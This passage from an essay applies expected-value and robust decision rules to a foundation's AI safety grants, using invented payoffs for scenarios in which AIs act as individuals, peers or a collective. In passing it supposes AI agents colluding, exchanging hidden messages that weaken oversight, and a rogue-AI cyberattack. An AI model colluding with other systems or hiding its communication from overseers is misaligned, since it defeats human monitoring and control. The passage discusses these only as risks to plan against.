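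A board that uses one fixed set of odds for every investment will miss these effects. Simply changing the odds for each investment is not enough either, because the payoffs measure how much danger a grant removes, not how much danger there was to begin with. The board also needs to estimate the danger in each scenario if it funds nothing. It can then choose the investment that leaves the least danger:

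remaining danger = Σ *p*(scenario, given the grant) × (danger without the grant − payoff).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the danger without a grant is 200 points among individuals, 220 among peers and 300 with a collective. By the individuals forecaster's odds, the expected danger is 226 points, and group-level work removes 36 of them, leaving 190. Now suppose this work connects every agent to one monitoring platform, which also makes it easier for them to act as one. If that moves 10 percentage points of probability from individuals to a collective, the score for group-level work rises from 36 to 43, because there is more joint behaviour to catch. But the expected danger before subtracting that reduction rises from 226 to 236, so 193 points remain. The investment scores higher on the payoff table even though it leaves slightly more danger than it would have without the shift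 in probability.

Under the formula, whether shaping is worth the money depends heavily on how much more dangerous one scenario is than another. On these figures, moving one percentage point of probability from a collective to individuals saves one point. The forecaster gives the collective a probability of only 20 per cent, so a grant that did only this could save at most 20 points, while single-system work saves 61. If the danger from a collective were 1,100 points instead of 300, each percentage point moved would save nine points, and moving seven would be enough to beat single-system work.

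Minimax regret needs a different repair because it compares options within the same scenario, which makes little sense if choosing another option would have produced another scenario. The board can redefine its columns so that no grant affects which one applies. One column might be "AIs become a collective whatever we fund" and another "AIs become a collective unless we fund separation". A grant for separation would get credit for preventing the collective in the second column but not in the first. If each of the four investments could lead to any of the three scenarios, there would be 3⁴ = 81 possible columns, although the board could discard most as implausible.

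A hedge can also undermine a shaping action. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, where standing your ground may prevent an attack but backing away to get a head start may provoke one. Similarly, if a foundation hoped to keep AIs separate but funded bargaining protocols in case they became peers, the AIs could use those protocols to start working together.

It is also unclear which scenario a funder should try to bring about. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that many interacting agents may be easier to govern than one powerful AI, because overseers can regulate visible transactions instead of trying to interpret a model's hidden reasoning. This argument is weaker if the agents can exchange hidden messages. Separate AIs would be less able to collude, but also less able to resolve conflicts between the people they serve. The Army's planners likewise found it surprisingly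 hard to agree whether some of their imagined futures were desirable. They also found it easier to influence weapons technology than world politics, and a foundation has much less influence over how models are trained than the companies that train them do.

### Preparing without choosing a scenario

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to help organisations coordinate their hedges. A public authority would maintain a library of possible AI crises. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and incompatible plans, and the participants would practise their responses together.

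For example, the library could include a case in which agents from two developers begin to act as one. One company might plan to shut down its agents, while a hospital system plans to rely on them in an emergency. The two could see that their plans conflict without agreeing on how likely the case is.

Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and might require companies to post a bond they would lose if they failed to act. The same idea could help a foundation commit to releasing its reserve. But organisations could file plans they did not intend to follow, or companies could persuade the authority to leave out the most expensive scenarios. Mengesha also warns that false alarms would damage trust in the triggers and that missed alarms would let harm build up.

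Mengesha argues against waiting for a crisis to make people cooperate. Nuclear safety and public health institutions built up trust over decades, but there may not be that much time with AI. A basic registry would need only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, so a few companies or one country could start one. Funding it seems reasonable under any of the forecasters' odds, although the most reckless companies would probably be the last to join.

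In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar thinking to rivalry between states. They worry that governments will race towards artificial general intelligence because they expect the first to reach it to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they recommend that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

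Jackson's RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), compares competition in AI to a marathon in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He describes resilience as a hedge, since a country that loses the race to build advanced AI could still benefit more overall if the winner suffers more damage.

These strategies mainly concern uncertainty about who builds advanced AI and when, not whether AIs will act together. Like other resilience work, they would offer little protection against a collective that struck everywhere at once. Even a less severe attack would require governments to work out quickly what they were facing. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior US officials found they needed to find out who was responsible before they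 could shape an international response. Tools for tracing an attack to its source would be useful whether it came from one AI, several cooperating AIs or a collective, and governments would need them ready beforehand.

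## Is robustness a reason to depart from expected value?

Minimax regret leads the foundation to general resilience, which none of the three forecasters ranks first by her own odds. Anderson and Zachary say planners like the rule because it is conservative and needs no probabilities. Some funders simply like caution, but the point about probabilities belongs to a more general argument:

1. The evidence does not justify any single set of odds for the scenarios.
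2. Ranking options by expected value requires a single set of odds.
3. A rule that does without one is therefore better.

### Can the board justify one set of odds?

The philosopher John Broome accepts the first premise for climate change but rejects the conclusion. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) report in *Tough enough?* that he advises making a best guess at the probabilities and maximising expected value anyway. On this view, the board can use its own odds even if a reasonable person could hold different ones.

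However, a small change in a best guess can change which option has the highest expected value. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2012) describes a robot that falls downstairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. It has broken either one cake, which the client will accept, or ten, which the client won't. Continuing is worth 10,000 points in the first case and −10,000 in the second, going back for new cakes is worth zero, and checking the box first is worth 5,001 or −4,999. To maximise expected value, the robot should check if it thinks the two cases are equally likely, go back if it thinks ten broken cakes are 51 per cent likely, and continue if it thinks one broken cake is 51 per cent likely.

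This is less damaging than it looks, because the options are almost equally good near the point where the choice changes. The foundation's bigger problem is that its members disagree widely about the odds. If the forecaster who expects a collective is right about the odds, the option chosen by the forecaster who expects individuals would lose 17 points.

The board could use several sets of odds instead of one, but it would have to justify its choice of sets. Halpern and Leung ask why the robot should be sure that the chance of a cake breaking is either exactly one in a thousand or exactly one in a hundred, rather than something in between. The first premise is still plausible for a board whose members cannot persuade one another, but less so for a donor acting alone, who only has to satisfy herself.

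### Does expected value need one?

Rough odds are often enough to rank investments by expected value, though calculating an exact expected value requires exact odds. With the invented payoffs, single-system work ranks first whenever the probability of the individuals scenario is above about 43 per cent, however the remaining probability is divided between peers and a collective.

A good description of the problem can also reduce the number of probabilities needed. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) discusses a study of Boston's reservoirs by Brown and colleagues, who set a target of fully meeting demand with 95 per cent reliability, then worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing system miss it. This left two states of the world, "too dry" and "wet enough", so climate scientists had to estimate only one probability instead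 of producing a detailed regional forecast.

Helgeson thinks this kind of framing is the main contribution of methods for deep uncertainty. Decision theorists usually start with a finished table of options and scenarios, but the deeper the uncertainty, the more of the difficulty lies in making the table. If so, the board could use RDM to decide what goes into its table and expected value to choose among the options.

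The two steps are hard to separate completely. In a study of Californian water supply, Groves and Lempert reduced 16 uncertain inputs to two boxes where a plan tended to fail. In one box, "Rapid Growth", the plan still succeeded in 39 per cent of the simulations. The box may be good enough for a warning, but to calculate an expected value the planners would need the plan's average result inside it, which requires probabilities for the futures it contains. Helgeson adds that boxes drawn around one favoured plan may be a poor basis for judging the alternatives.

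### Are robust rules better?

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if robust rules avoid the same problem and lead to better choices. Mogensen and Thorstad find little direct evidence that they do. The methods are too recent for their long-term results to be visible, and existing studies mostly examine how decision-makers use and perceive them.

Mogensen and Thorstad therefore turn to our intuitions about sensible choice for a reason to depart from expected value. A policy that is best under our best-guess probabilities may be catastrophic under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out, and it seems unwise to ignore this.

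Several existing rules for using a set of odds handle this problem poorly. One permits any option that is best by at least one forecaster's odds, so the board could choose anything except resilience. A stricter rule permits only options that are best by every forecaster's odds, which would rule out every option. A third ranks options by the lowest expected value any forecaster gives them, which favours resilience. Mogensen and Thorstad object that such rules let one or two forecasts determine the choice, regardless of the others.

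Instead of maximizing expected value, the board could use robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that is good enough under the widest range of odds. But measuring that range may require implicit probabilities, and it is unclear why the board should accept an option that is only good enough.

#### Hidden probabilities

To say that an option does well under most of the odds, the board must decide how much weight to give each set of odds. If it treats the three forecasters as equally likely to be right, then, as Leonard Savage pointed out, the average of their odds gives it ordinary probabilities. These are 30 per cent for individuals, 37 for peers and 33 for a collective, and the board could use them to maximise expected value.

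Mogensen and Thorstad reply that weights are probabilities only if exactly one member of the set of odds is correct. Some philosophers, including James M. Joyce, hold that incomplete evidence supports the whole set, with no single member being the right answer. A weight would then measure how much of the set favours an option, not how likely that option is to be right.

Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people their reply will persuade. People who use RDM often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists. Most RDM studies also count futures instead of sets of odds, and exactly one future will happen. If analysts prefer the plan that succeeds in the largest share of 1,000 simulated futures, they are maximising expected value, with each future given equal odds, success worth one and failure worth zero. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this about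 their own measure of robustness in 1972. Mogensen and Thorstad's reply therefore doesn't defend the most common form of RDM.

#### Why settle for good enough?

A board that cares about robustness could still want the best option. In 1966 Starr proposed choosing the option that is best under the largest share of all possible odds. For the foundation, that is single-system work, which is best under about 39 per cent of them, compared with 30 per cent for group-level work, 29 per cent for interaction work and less than 2 per cent for resilience. But if the board only requires an expected value of at least 50 points, resilience meets that requirement under all possible odds, and no other option meets it under more than 46 per cent of them.

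The economist Herbert Simon defended satisficing as a way to search. A shopper who examines apples one at a time can sensibly stop at the first good one. The board already has all four applications, so this reason for satisficing doesn't apply.

Mogensen and Thorstad find a better reason in voting theory, by treating each set of odds as a voter. Starr's rule is then like an election in which each voter picks one candidate. If the single-system team submitted two versions of its project, each slightly better under half of the sets of odds that had favoured the original, each version would get about 20 per cent of the votes and group-level work would win with 30. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, where voters can support every candidate they find acceptable. Most voters who approved of one version would approve of the other, so splitting the project would do little harm.

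This defence requires a fixed threshold, such as 50 points. RDM studies usually set the threshold in terms of regret, which changes when a new option raises the best available payoff. RDM's developers prefer regret because leaders want to avoid choices that look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad give this reason less weight, and note that regret is a strange measure of catastrophe. If we discovered that a runaway greenhouse effect had become unavoidable, that would be a catastrophe even though nobody would regret their choice of policy.

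They also admit that showing that approval voting beats one alternative does not show that it is the best method. For example, with a threshold of 50, all three of the foundation's forecasters approve of resilience, so it wins under approval voting. But if the board compares the options in pairs by majority vote, group-level work beats resilience, while interaction work beats both group-level and single-system work and ties with resilience. Someone who thinks majorities should decide would therefore choose interaction work.

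### Choosing with several sets of odds

Halpern and Leung describe a general form of the rule that Anderson and Zachary recommend. This general form lies between expected value and minimax regret. For each option, the board finds the highest expected regret under any set of odds it considers, then chooses the option for which that figure is lowest. The ranking is the same as expected value's if the board considers only one set of odds, and the same as minimax regret's if it considers all possible odds.

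The board has already compared its options in a similar way, by how much each would lose under a forecaster's odds. The table lists these losses, or shortfalls, followed by each option's expected value averaged across the three forecasts.

| Investment | Individuals forecaster's shortfall | Peers forecaster's shortfall | Collective forecaster's shortfall | Largest shortfall | Average expected value |
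| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-system work | 0 | 14 | 17 | 17 | 48.3 |
| Interaction work | 14 | 0 | 7 | 14 | **51.7** |
| Group-level work | 25 | 7 | 0 | 25 | 48 |
| General resilience | 11 | 8 | 7 | **11** | 50 |

Resilience's largest shortfall is smaller than that of any other option. Halpern and Leung compare each option with the best one in each scenario. Their method adds 24 or 25 points to every shortfall here but doesn't change the ranking.

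If the board averages the forecasts instead, interaction work has the higher expected value by 1.7 points, but its maximum regret is 60, compared with 40 for resilience. A defender of expected value would accept this because the regret of 60 occurs only if AIs act as individuals, which has a 30 per cent chance under the averaged odds. In the more likely peers scenario, interaction work scores 30 points more than resilience. A defender of robustness would reply that 1.7 points is a tiny gain, calculated from odds that no member holds, and that the board would give it up to avoid a much larger regret.

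Both methods depend on who is on the board. If a fourth member joined and agreed with the individuals forecaster, the average would favour single-system work over interaction work by one point. The largest shortfalls would not change, because they depend on which opinions are present, not on how many people hold them. But if the individuals forecaster resigned, interaction and group-level work would tie with a largest shortfall of 7, and resilience would have one of 8.

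Halpern and Leung also suggest weighting each set of odds by how well it has predicted events. If the individuals forecaster had thought an earlier event half as likely as the other two did, and it then happened, her weight would fall to one half. If she kept the same odds for the scenarios and the board halved her shortfalls, interaction work would beat resilience, with a shortfall of 7 against 8. As evidence accumulates, the method approaches expected value. However, they warn that it suits only stable processes, such as repeated flips of the same coin, and AI development is hardly stable.

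### Simple rules and poor models

Robust rules have a more practical defence that is compatible with keeping expected value as an ideal. An analyst overfits when she treats accidents in her data as real patterns. The more precisely she optimises, the more her choice depends on such errors, which is also how the optimizer's curse arises. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* explains that simple rules sometimes do better than complex ones for this reason, even when the extra calculation takes no time or effort. For example, investors who divide their money equally among the available types of asset sometimes do as well as institutions with elaborate strategies.

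The foundation could copy them and give a quarter of its budget to each investment. With constant returns, the largest shortfall would be 12.5 points, lower than for any single investment except resilience, and the board would not need to estimate any payoffs or odds. Maximising expected value under the averaged forecasts is more sensitive to error. If interaction work were worth 75 points among peers instead of 80, its average expected value would fall to 49.8 and resilience would rank first. Under minimax regret, no error of less than 20 points in a single payoff would change the choice.

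But a stable rule can be inaccurate. One that always funded resilience would be perfectly stable because no evidence could change its choice. Minimax regret can also depend heavily on one inflated promise, as the fifth team's application showed. Someone maximising expected value can handle noisy estimates by shrinking them towards a prior, or by using a simple rule wherever it gives better results on average. The overfitting argument therefore supports using simple rules to pursue expected value, not abandoning expected value as the goal.

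It is also unclear whether simple rules work for this kind of decision. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* points out that institutions have more resources than individuals and often face higher stakes, so saving effort matters less. A shopper can take the first good apple she sees, but someone buying an orchard should look longer. Investors can also test their rules on plenty of market data, while we have no past arrivals of advanced AI to test ours on.

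### Is minimising regret too cautious?

People are averse to ambiguity if they prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. A little ambiguity aversion seems reasonable to many people, but critics object that minimax regret takes it to an extreme. Halpern and Leung's result illustrates the objection by showing that the rule considers every possible set of odds and scores each option as if its worst scenario were certain.

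A rule associated with the economist Leonid Hurwicz allows less extreme attitudes. The board takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values that any forecaster gives an option. The lowest and highest values are both 50 points for resilience, and 47 and 58 for interaction work. The board has to be fairly pessimistic to choose resilience, giving the highest value a weight of less than about 27 per cent. Above that it chooses interaction work, and above 70 per cent it chooses single-system work.

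Defenders of RDM can reply that the method doesn't require anyone to minimise the largest regret. Mogensen and Thorstad themselves reject Hurwicz's rule because it ignores moderate forecasts. A board can also leave out odds it finds absurd, but then it has to judge which odds are plausible. The argument for robust rules began with doubts about whether it could do that.

### One funder among many

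The board has so far compared its options as if nobody else were funding AI safety, which makes hedging look more important than it is. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that in simple cases a donor does the most expected good by giving to a single charity. An investor may reasonably accept a lower average return to protect her savings, but Snowden thinks we should not be risk-averse in this way when other people's welfare is at stake. He allows that donors may have reasons to split their money in more complicated cases.

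Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2022) show in *On the desire to make a difference* that people who are risk-averse about their own impact can reject an option even when its chance of reaching every level of overall good is no lower than the alternative's. When many people, such as a group of funders, have these preferences, the result can be worse for everyone they want to help.

A similar problem arises when funders minimise regret separately. Suppose two foundations each have half of the money, and returns diminish as before, so that half the money buys 70 per cent of an investment's full payoff. If each minimises regret over its own grant and ignores the other, both fund resilience and together achieve 50 points in every scenario. If one instead funded single-system work and the other group-level work, their specialised grants would hedge each other and together achieve at least 63 points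 in every scenario.

Worrying about one's own impact can also favour doing nothing. *Better difference-making views* argues that this concern gives a special status to whatever would happen by default, and that almost any action has some chance of backfiring. A foundation that thought this way might refuse to fund interaction work because it could strengthen a collective, even if the work made a good outcome more likely overall.

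It therefore seems better for a foundation to consider the field's whole portfolio and fund what is missing. If other funders concentrate on single-system work, a grant for group-level work may be a good hedge for the field even though it looks like a gamble for the foundation. Specialising would also let the foundation's staff learn one area well. But this approach only works if funders know what the others are funding. Otherwise they may all read the same forecasts and choose the same speciality, which would leave the field without a hedge.

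### Worldview diversification

*Worldview Diversification* describes how Coefficient Giving, a large funder, handles a related problem. Coefficient Giving divides its money among four worldviews, or sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it, because it finds several plausible. The four emphasise global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals. Coefficient Giving thinks smaller donors can sensibly focus on one area.

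Spreading money across worldviews does not have to conflict with maximising expected value. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky says his organisation aims to be risk-neutral, and gives an example with ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. He assumes that spending ten times as much on a worldview achieves only twice as much good. If a tenth of the budget does one unit of good under an ordinary worldview, spending everything on the best one does 5 × 2 = 10 units, while dividing the money equally does 5 + 9 = 14. On these assumptions, dividing the money equally does more good as long as the best worldview is less than nine times as good as each of the others.

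Karnofsky also imagines people with different values making a deal before they know who will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets most of the money should spend some of it on the others' priorities. The foundation's forecasters could make a similar deal before knowing who would chair the board. Each would give up some expected value if she became chair, in return for protection if someone else did.

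Coefficient Giving now thinks its strongest argument is that some moral views can't be compared on a common scale. That argument doesn't help the foundation, whose members all want less risk from AI and disagree only about the facts. Coefficient Giving's practical reasons apply better. A funder that works in several areas keeps staff and contacts it can use if its views change, much like the small teams in a staged plan.

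Diversifying can also make a plan acceptable to people who disagree. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* points out that a set of projects can look good under every plausible view even if each project looks harmful under one of them. Suppose one project is worth 6 points by one forecast and −2 by another, while a second project is worth −2 by the first forecast and 6 by the other. Together they are worth 4 points by either forecast.

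### When the two approaches agree

The developers of RDM accept expected value when the odds are well known. RDM and expected value also agree when one option is best under every set of odds the board takes seriously.

When returns diminish, averaging the forecasts and minimising the largest shortfall can lead to the same budget, even if the forecasters disagree. Suppose returns diminish as before and the board allocates money in halves. Spending half on interaction work and half on resilience has the highest expected value under the averaged odds, at 71.2 points. Its largest shortfall for any forecaster is 9.8 points, which ties for the lowest with an equal split between single-system and group-level work.

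Plain minimax regret still favours the split between single-system and group-level work, because interaction work and resilience would together achieve only 56 of a possible 98 points if AIs acted as individuals. No forecaster gives that scenario more than a 50 per cent chance, but minimax regret gives it as much influence as if it were certain.

The approaches are most likely to conflict when returns diminish slowly, the investments suit different scenarios, and a plan does very badly under odds that only one member believes. Averaging the forecasts gives that member less influence as more people disagree with her, while a rule based on the largest shortfall gives her the same influence however many disagree. If the others think her odds are far-fetched, they can leave them out, but that requires the kind of judgement about likelihood that robust rules were supposed to avoid.
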